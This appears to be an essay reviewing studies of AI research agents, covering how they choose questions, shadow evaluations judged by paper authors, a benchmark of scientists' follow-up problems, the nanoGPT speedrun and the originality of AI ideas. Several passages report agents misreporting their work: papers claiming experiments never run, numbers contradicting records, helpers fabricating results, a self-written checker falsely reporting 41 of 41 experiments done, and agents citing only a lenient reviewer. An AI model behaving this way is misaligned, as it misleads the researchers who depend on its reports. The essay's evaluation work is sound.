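Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that because AI methods need a number to optimise and usually a lot of data, they pull research towards problems that offer both. They invoke the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest and ends up assuming that the rest doesn't matter. Their running example is the search for solid battery electrolytes. An AI system can propose materials that conduct ions well, but scientists, not the system,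 decide beforehand whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is what currently holds batteries back.

Bisht and colleagues rely mainly on Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63%. These findings support the idea that AI draws human scientists towards data-rich problems, but the study did not test which problems agents would choose on their own. Bisht and colleagues also limit their case to the natural sciences, where checking a result can take months, and accept that autonomy is more feasible in mathematics. Machine learning falls between the two, since many experiments are quick but their meaning is often unclear.

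### Breaking an open question into parts

One reply is that open questions can usually be broken into structured ones. Simon's example was an architect, who starts with almost no specification for a house but soon divides it into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure into supports, roofing and utilities. Heating the house then becomes a well-structured problem of keeping the rooms at 70°F in a known climate. He found the same pattern in the design of British battleships, which about 14 departments worked on. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they reduced a broad worry about supervising stronger AI systems to a single score.

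Simon acknowledged that people who solve the parts separately tend to neglect the connections between them, and that a later decision can undo an earlier one. The shipbuilders held conferences to settle such conflicts. Research is harder still because the most important part may not be on anyone's list. Someone planning a project on arithmetic would sensibly include "raise the accuracy on unseen sums" but would not have thought to include "find out why success came so late".

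Open-ended research also requires someone to divide a broad question into smaller problems. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, argued that finding a problem is itself ordinary problem solving, often prompted by surprise. In 1935, as a student, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. Economics had taught him to expect officials to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. None did, and he couldn't see how they could have. This led him to ask how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice, and he drew smaller problems from that question for 52 years.

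Herbert Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built a program, KEKADA, that responded to unexpected results by looking for explanations, and used it to simulate the research in which Hans Krebs discovered how the body makes urea. If Simon was right, machines can acquire the skill of choosing questions, and the gap between searching and choosing is a limit of particular systems, not a permanent one. His evidence is weaker than this claim, because the programs began from much the same starting conditions as the original discoverers, and somebody who already knew the discovery had to select those conditions. Simon also admitted that he had not worked out what KEKADA would need to repeat his own discovery.

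### Admired science that was hill-climbing

The importance of choosing deep questions in science is also easy to exaggerate. MIT Technology Review attributes the rapid progress of deep learning more to trial and error than to understanding, with researchers copying what worked and adding their own tricks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a celebrated success on a problem with a clear score. Bisht and colleagues respond that scientists had formally stated the problem decades earlier and had an unambiguous way to check the answers.

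AlphaFold shows that an excellent answer to a structured question can be major science, so an agent doesn't need to be good at choosing questions to produce important results. But it gives no reason to think that a system that can answer such a question could also have posed it. Deep learning is less clear-cut, because many groups were trying to improve results on different benchmarks at once, and people kept deciding which benchmarks had stopped being informative. An agent with one fixed metric does only part of this work.

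### Taste or diversity

Researchers often call the ability to pick promising questions and approaches "research taste". Wen and colleagues doubt that agents need it. They suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, trying many different ideas might achieve the same result. An elegant idea can perform worse than a plain one, so testing both may be more efficient than guessing which is better.

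The researchers' own experiment partly supports this. Nine agents that started from distinct research directions improved faster and reached a higher score than nine that did not. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions. Diverse directions evidently helped, but people had to supply them. In development runs, the researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed towards the same few approaches, many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and the results were much worse.

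Using several different models may not add much variety either. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses that would extend published papers. By a standard measure of diversity, ten hypotheses in materials science amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas when they all came from one model, and only 3.6 when each came from a different model. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

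*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human researchers, using more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four research areas. As a group, the models could cite as wide a range of papers as the researchers did, and they took up similar tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. They reached only 18% of the human level in matching the ideas that researchers went on to pursue. This measure of taste is imperfect, because a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The models' variety in reading and topics did not translate into good plans, though some of the low-rated ideas might still have worked, since the experts were judging plans and not results.

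How far diversity can replace taste depends heavily on how much it costs to test each idea. Suppose one idea in 100 is good. If a program can test each idea for $20, finding a good one costs about $2,000 on average. If each idea needs a research project with a $3,000 budget, like the ones Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, finding a good one costs about $300,000, and experts have to read around 100 papers to recognise it. Wen and colleagues had an automatic score, so they worked in a setting where taste matters least.

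Models may also be able to learn taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports on a model trained with citations as the signal of quality. Its judgements held up on papers from later years and from fields it had not seen. A second model, trained against those judgements, proposed ideas that were rated higher for potential impact than those of strong language models. But using citations this way turns taste into a structured task, and researchers cite papers for being fashionable or useful as well as for being right. Testing whether such a model has learned to recognise good research or popular research would require carrying out the ideas it recommends, along with some that it rejects.

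## How do agents do when the question is open?

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so the agent couldn't have looked up the answer or learned it in training. They then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

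### Two questions, two rejections

Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was the study of personas in language models. The other concerned models such as TabPFN, which predict missing entries in a table from completed rows, without further training. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from those rows. The agent had to design an alarm to detect such drops, ignore harmless changes in the data, and use something that only this kind of model offers.

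Claude Opus 4.8 took on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each, besides the $3,000 of model usage, it had graphics chips for experiments, access to the web and several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The original deadline was five days. Both agents handed in papers that their own AI reviewer rated a "weak reject", so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day to improve. The authors then gave these scores:

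| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The literature reviews impressed the authors, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

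### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five weaknesses, including poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's alternative, an alarm that works with any model, closely followed two earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes.

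The agents were also uncreative when a study design turned out to be flawed. The personas agent picked five traits, such as cheerful and verbose, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. It had trained the models on text typical of those traits, so the measure was partly circular. Both the agent's AI reviewer and the human reviewer, David Africa, questioned the traits and the word lists. The agents usually answered such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and by the end the AI reviewer was complaining of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

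Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the goal was out of reach. The paper went through ten rounds of AI review and received a weak reject each time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had required a paper and offered no way to abstain, which may have encouraged this.

The agents also managed time and money poorly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five, and finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent. Both agents lost track of their instructions over the long runs. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject their papers without review. One never used its paid credit for the best AI reviewer.

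### How much two papers can show

The scaffold may have contributed to the poor results. A bug in OpenClaw reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. To check whether the scaffold mattered, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for testing its best candidate or writing the paper. It found and used a real data set that had shifted over time or place, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mainly on artificial changes, but neither agent made a novel contribution.

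The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches. In a side comment, Africa said the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which an independent reviewer could not have said. The main objections don't depend on such preferences, since anyone could object to ruling out a whole class of methods after a few failures. It is harder to say how a person would have done, because the human authors had months and nobody tried the same questions under the agents' limits.

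The team that designed the study is known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. It published the reviews so that others could check its reading of them, and AI as Normal Technology says it would like people with opposing views on the core team for future studies.

The study's coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents settled on a conclusion early and could no longer take in evidence against it. Starting a fresh agent with no memory of the failed work might overcome the second problem, but it wouldn't help if the model had no better ideas. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agents rarely used this option, though it was available to them.

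### Fifteen follow-ups set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested many more problems but gave the agents more guidance. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half of the 15 directions called for exploration and had no single score to improve. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results become useless.

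The scientists also set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet, and the agents saw all of them. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can devise and carry out experiments to meet those conditions, not whether it can decide what would count as success.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and, where the work needed it, eight H200 chips. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds. A valid submission had to meet three conditions:

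- Integrity: the paper's claims are honest and match the code and records.
- Completeness: the submission includes everything the task required.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's standard for success.

None of the 135 submissions met all three criteria, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper reported work that the agent had not done. Many submissions had several of these faults.

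The agents differed widely, however. Under strict grading, a submission must pass every item on the list for a condition. Lee and colleagues also report an "almost" grade, which requires 90% of the items. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed:

| | Integrity, strict | Integrity, almost | Completeness, almost | Sufficiency, almost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
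| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict grading, only one submission was complete, a paper by GPT-6 Astra that also passed on integrity, and none met the scientist's standard.

### The effect of all-or-nothing grading

When grading requires an agent to pass every item on a list, fairly good work can score zero, and a moderate difference in quality can produce a large difference in results. Suppose a list has 20 independent items. An agent with an 84% chance of passing each one, about GPT-6 Astra's average on the items for completeness and sufficiency, would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. At 98%, its average for integrity, it would pass them all about 67% of the time.

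The lenient grade doesn't change the overall result much. A paper that meets all three conditions must meet the hardest one, so at most four of GPT-6 Astra's papers, three of Opus 5.5's and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's could have met all three at the 90% level. That is a total of at most eight papers out of 135.

Required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, were inadequate in 128 submissions. A scientist might forgive these paperwork faults in an otherwise excellent paper. But 104 submissions had inadequate analysis or explanation of their results, and 83 missed the scientific targets. Nobody has yet carried out these follow-ups, so there is no human paper to use in judging how demanding the standard is.

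GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, including its own. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise papers by three other agents, without telling them which agent had written each one. The grader's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had met its goal. On scientific quality and impact, they matched only 64% of the criticisms its list covered. The grader evidently detected the failures experts saw. The check can't show whether it also faulted work they would have accepted, or whether it graded its own papers leniently.

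Lee and colleagues' integrity results seem to conflict with those of Kirgis and colleagues, who found no significant reward hacking by Opus 4.8. In Lee and colleagues' study, the same model failed on integrity in all 15 of its follow-ups. This is partly because Lee and colleagues counted careless mismatches as failures, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusion more appealing. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers, and it caught five cases in which helpers had made up or misrepresented results. Still, nine of Opus 4.8's follow-ups claimed work that it had not done, which strict grading alone can't easily explain.

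### From idea to paper, and agents that choose their own measures

Some of the same problems appear in an earlier study with weaker models. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) followed four attempts to take a research idea from proposal to paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and Claude models wrote the code. Three of the attempts failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two complex methods for planning in a simulated world. When training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps, the agent switched to a simpler method, dropping the idea it was meant to test. The agents also went ahead with a comparison even though their baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any result meaningless.

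The fourth attempt tested whether the variation in a model's answers could reveal jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its safety training, and found that this method often fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. But the agents had considerable help from people, who chose among the proposed ideas, stopped most failing experiments, edited the text and noticed degenerate output that the agents had missed. Four ideas are also too few to show why only one succeeded.

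In November 2026, the startup Synthetic Sciences released FrontierML, a benchmark of open problems in machine learning. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, each agent gets 12 hours and H100 chips to work on a problem, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each parameter should change. The agent has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. A hidden evaluation then scores the model or method it submits.

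None of the five models tested reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average normalised score of 0.523, followed by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The averages alone don't show whether agents measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing but found no good method. The company has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, which could help distinguish the two failures. It also sells AI research agents, as YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences wants to hand every researcher an AI co-scientist* (2026) describes, so results from an independent group would be valuable.

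### Why acceptance at a conference is weak evidence

Despite these poor results, agents have had some success in peer review. The AI Scientist v2, one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested, wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Intology's system Zochi went further, with a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, though people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Both reviews were blind, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of shadow evaluations.

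But conference decisions depend heavily on chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues note that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a system produces good research unless the developer also discloses the rejections.

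Reviewers also have only a few hours and aren't expected to verify every detail. The most common fault in Lee and colleagues' submissions is a mismatch between the paper and its code, which would be hard to notice from the paper alone.

AI reviewers are cheaper but no more reliable. Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, describes ScientistTwo, a Google system whose papers scored higher than human papers accepted at leading conferences, but the scores came from AI reviewers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own. This tool was also the most lenient of those available to Kirgis and colleagues' agents, and it recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, even though the other tools gave harsher reviews.

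### Which failures persist

Technical problems now hinder agents much less than they used to. Trehan and Chopra's agents kept installing outdated software even when instructed to look up the current version. The agents in the shadow evaluations used newer models and solved nearly all such problems without help.

Fabrication also seems to be decreasing, at least in the strongest models. Lee and colleagues report that in *MLR-Bench* (2025), an earlier test of open-ended machine-learning research, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results on roughly 80% of tasks. Because those tasks were different, comparing models on Lee and colleagues' own 15 problems gives better evidence of a decrease. None of GPT-6 Astra's papers contradicted its code or its recorded numbers, and only one claimed work that it had not done. The number of submissions that strictly passed on integrity rose from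 zero with Opus 4.8 to four with Opus 5.5. Agents still exaggerate, however. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tests whether agents can invent new training methods, is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Agents' checks on their own work remain weak. Lee and colleagues read 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted limited checks as proof of success or ignored evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a program that checked its progress against that schedule. The program reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

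Agents have also tended to give up on difficult goals across several generations of models. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but only documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was designing a new way to model the forces between atoms. It acknowledged that its method missed the efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials, then wrote the paper. Acknowledging a shortfall is more honest than claiming success, so an agent can become more honest without getting better at research.

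Longer runs don't appear to help. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful link between how long a given agent worked and how well it did, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* likewise concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck. Better models may help more. On the completeness and sufficiency items, the pass rate rose from 60% for Opus 4.8 to 80% for Opus 5.5, and from 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84% for GPT-6 Astra.

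Choosing the question may be harder to improve than designing the study. Kirgis and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both supplied the questions, so their results provide little evidence about how well agents choose them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

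## How original are the methods that agents find?

An agent that works on a question people chose can still find an original way to answer it. In the shadow evaluations, the personas paper scored three out of four for originality even though it was rejected, while the alarm in the TabPFN paper closely followed two earlier methods. Originality scores are hard to interpret because "original" can mean several things, each difficult to measure.

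### Three meanings of "original"

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. She also described three ways of reaching a new idea: combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, exploring what the existing rules allow, and changing the rules so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. For research agents, her distinctions suggest three separate claims:

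- New to the agent: the agent worked the method out and did not remember it or look it up.
- New to the field: nobody had published the method before.
- New in kind: the method relies on a principle that earlier methods did not use, so it is more than a known principle applied to a new problem.

In 42 runs of the nanoGPT speedrun, agents discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because graphics chips don't give perfectly repeatable results. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the instructions. The finding may have been new to the agents, but researchers already knew about it. By contrast, the first person to apply a technique from image recognition to language models does something new to the field, though it may not be a new kind of idea.

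It is especially hard to show that a method is new to the agent, because language models are trained on much of the published literature. METR warns that ideas useful in the speedrun may already be in the models' training data, from public code or research papers. Even without internet access, an agent can reproduce a method it learned in training.

### What expert ratings measure

The largest studies of how experts rate AI-generated ideas date from 2024 and 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Their scores are out of date, but the problems they exposed in measuring originality remain.

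Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in language technology to each write a project proposal on new ways of prompting language models. An AI system wrote proposals on the same topics, and a model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated the AI ideas as more novel, with an average score of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas. Most of the researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the AI ideas were not being compared with the researchers' best.

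The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked in the top and bottom quarters. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A similar test of NeurIPS 2021 reviewers, who were judging finished papers, gave 66%. Reviewers who found an idea exciting also tended to rate it as novel (the two scores had a correlation of 0.72).

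Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours on each and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after:

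| | Human ideas: plan | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: plan | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The fall in effectiveness scores is unsurprising, since reviewers of a plan have to guess whether it will work. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, because the researchers who carried out the ideas could change experimental details but not the core method. Reviewers' novelty ratings of the plans were probably based partly on hope that the ideas would succeed.

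In six AI projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the proposed study with human judges. This made the projects less ambitious and could explain part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. The finished human projects scored higher than the AI projects on every measure in the table, though with so few ideas, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but it does not establish whether the human ideas were better.

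### Searching for earlier work

A more direct test of whether an idea is new to the field is to look for earlier versions of it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to do this for 50 AI-written research documents. Most were proposals newly generated by a slightly modified and considerably cheaper version of the 2024 system, and ten were papers by the first version of The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and search for the source, whereas reviewers usually assume a proposal is honest.

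The experts found that in 24% of the 50 documents, the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step or took a significant part from two or three without credit, and those papers' authors confirmed it. The share rises to 36% when cases in which the authors could not be reached are included. The experts considered only two documents completely original. Two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples were among the confirmed cases.

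A search like this can't prove that an idea is new, because the searcher may miss an earlier paper that uses different terms. Gupta and Pruthi therefore regard their figures as a lower limit. But the figures could also be too high, because experts who expect plagiarism may see it in ordinary overlap, and authors may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. It is hard to know how much worse the AI documents were without human proposals searched just as suspiciously.

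A match with an earlier paper does not show how the agent arrived at the method. The agent could have remembered the paper from training, found it during its own literature search, or reached the same method independently. In the last case, the method would be new to the agent but not to the field.

Automatic checks could make such searches much less laborious, but the ones available at the time performed badly. The AI system's own novelty filter searched for similar papers and used a model to compare them with each proposal. It removed only about 1% of proposals and passed every one that experts later identified as a direct copy. Gupta and Pruthi also had a model write disguised copies of 480 published papers. Common detection tools were inadequate even for these, which should have been easier to catch because each copied a single source.

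Models were also poor judges of new ideas. Given two conference submissions rewritten as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the ideas in the 2024 study, it agreed with the experts only 53.3% of the time, again barely better than guessing. Current models may judge new ideas better, but accuracy on published papers isn't enough to show this.

### Variety across many ideas

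An idea that looks original on its own may be one that the system produces repeatedly. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Researchers usually measure such repetition with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The more closely two embeddings point in the same direction, the closer their similarity is to 1. Si and colleagues treated ideas with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates.

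Bisht and colleagues also applied this kind of measure to the follow-up hypotheses that their 12 models proposed for about 100 published papers. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different providers' models. In biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Switching to another company's model therefore added little variety. The researchers likewise found a small gain in distinct ideas with a second measure.

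They suspect that the cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people like. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares only finished models, which also share much of their training data. It also doesn't compare the models with human scientists. Hypotheses that extend the same paper share a subject and a vocabulary, so ten scientists might produce fairly similar ones too.

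*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) comes closer to a human comparison. The researchers took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to each one. Models then had to propose a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. Two models that the researchers examined closely produced ideas that were more similar to each other (0.83 on average) than to the human ideas (0.72 for one model and 0.78 for the other). However, each set of earlier works was paired with only one human idea, so the results don't show how similar two people's ideas would have been.

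Variety also differs from originality. A random list of ideas would be highly varied without necessarily being original. And if 12 models all proposed the same hypothesis, they would score badly on variety even if no scientist had ever considered it.

### What the speedrun agents found

Working methods offer better evidence than proposals, because they have at least passed a test. Prime Intellect's August 2026 speedrun experiment is especially useful because the agents had no internet access and knew only that a better method than the baseline existed. The table shows the best result for ten of the 18 models. The last column is the share of the gap between the baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600 that the agent closed:

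| | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20.3% |
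| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

The ranking is approximate because the runs lasted from about one to nine days, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists DeepSeek's run as still in progress.

Prime Intellect judged that none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked all resembled published ones, including limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging weights near the end of training. Almost every model found the same changes, so the large differences in score came mostly from how well the agents experimented.

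Weaker agents would drop a family of ideas after one run with an unlucky seed, or treat a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger agents repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record when a later change made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

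Some agents also investigated why a method worked. Kimi K3 built a small simulation of one step in the optimizer and found settings that made the step almost mathematically perfect. In real training, however, they gave a slightly worse loss (3.2890 against 3.2868), so the agent revised its hypothesis. Such investigation is good scientific practice, and it can teach the agent something new even when the resulting method is not new to the field.

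Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new methods comes from the models or from the contest. The agents could change only the optimizer and a few other settings, and small, familiar changes earned steady rewards. AI systems have produced original proofs in mathematics, so a general inability to find anything new is unlikely. Access to the literature may make agents less original. In a few trials, the models seemed slightly less creative when they had a tool for searching papers, and in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, agents may have focused too much on existing entries.

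Prime Intellect's judgment about novelty also needs an independent check. It describes no formal procedure for deciding what counts as fundamentally new, and it doesn't apply the same test to the human entries that took the record to 2,600. Other researchers could use the published records to define such a procedure and apply it to the human entries too.

### Muon and the low-hanging apples

People have found at least one much deeper improvement through the speedrun. Muon, an optimizer introduced in October 2024, treats the update to each layer of a network as a matrix and adjusts that matrix so that the layer changes by a similar amount in every direction, instead of mostly along a few dominant ones. In the original version of the contest, which measures training time, Muon cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. METR notes that developers have since used it in much larger models,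 including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

As of April 2026, four recent records on the leaderboard were credited to AI agents. One replaced slow loops with faster library functions, for a gain of about 1.2%. Another combined two operations on the graphics chip to avoid storing an intermediate result, which gained about 0.9%. Karpathy's Autoresearch had a larger effect by combining small changes. Over about two days, it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time to match GPT-2, an early language model, by 11%. Karpathy considers these real improvements that he had missed, though not groundbreaking research.

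One possible explanation is that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then get stuck until a stronger model can find harder ones or a human discovery, such as Muon, creates new easy ones. This would explain how agents can beat a human record without finding anything deep. It also implies that doubling an agent's budget may add little once the easy improvements are gone.

The speedrun results only partly fit the idea that agents find just the easy improvements. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro set no new records after the first day, but Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week. That is a long time to keep finding easy improvements, though the agent started from a baseline that people had already shown how to improve.

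Comparing Muon with the agents' patches also exaggerates the difference between people and agents. Muon came early, when there was more time to save. By early 2026, entrants had set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4, so a 1% gain meant saving about a second. Muon is also one of the best human contributions. It was already part of the baseline in Prime Intellect's experiment, so the agents there could not have discovered it. A fairer comparison would use ordinary human entries from the same months as the agents' entries.

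### Does recombination rule out originality?

Much human research recombines existing ideas, so it would count as unoriginal by the standard that critics often apply to agents' methods. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) opens with a remark that an idea is "nothing more nor less than a new combination of old elements". The Muon optimizer relies on Newton–Schulz iteration, a numerical method much older than language models, and earlier optimizers had already treated updates as matrices. Another successful speedrun entry cut training time by about 8% by using a pattern of connections from a 2015 image-analysis network in a language model.

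Recombination counts against agents only if they do it more often than people do, or less productively. Chen and colleagues provide evidence that it is more common in models' ideas. They had a model sort each idea by the gap it aimed to fill and the approach it took. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 5.1% of the human ideas, but in 22.5% to 38.7% of those from the nine models tested. Models justified 47.1% to 64.2% of their ideas by saying that two lines of work needed connecting, compared with 12.1% for people. Human authors were more likely to replace one faulty component or separate two mechanisms that others had confused.

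The pattern grew stronger when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, with the share of its ideas that aimed to connect separate lines of work rising from 49.7% to 71.1%. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers, not just the abstracts, didn't bring their ideas closer to the human ones either.

The size of the difference is uncertain, however. The models were given a handful of papers and told to find gaps across them, which encourages answers that combine the papers. Rewording the instructions changed the results little, but the human authors were never given this task. They had months of failed experiments and conversations to draw on, and the comparison included only the ideas they published, while it included every model's first answer. An agent that tests its ideas and discards the failures might end up with a different mix.

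The categories also describe how an idea is presented more than how much of it is borrowed. A paper that replaces one component of a method would not count as a combination, even if the replacement came from another field. Combinations are also not necessarily shallow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured them too, but its proposals scored slightly higher than the human ones for identifying a precise obstacle, and lower for generic wording.

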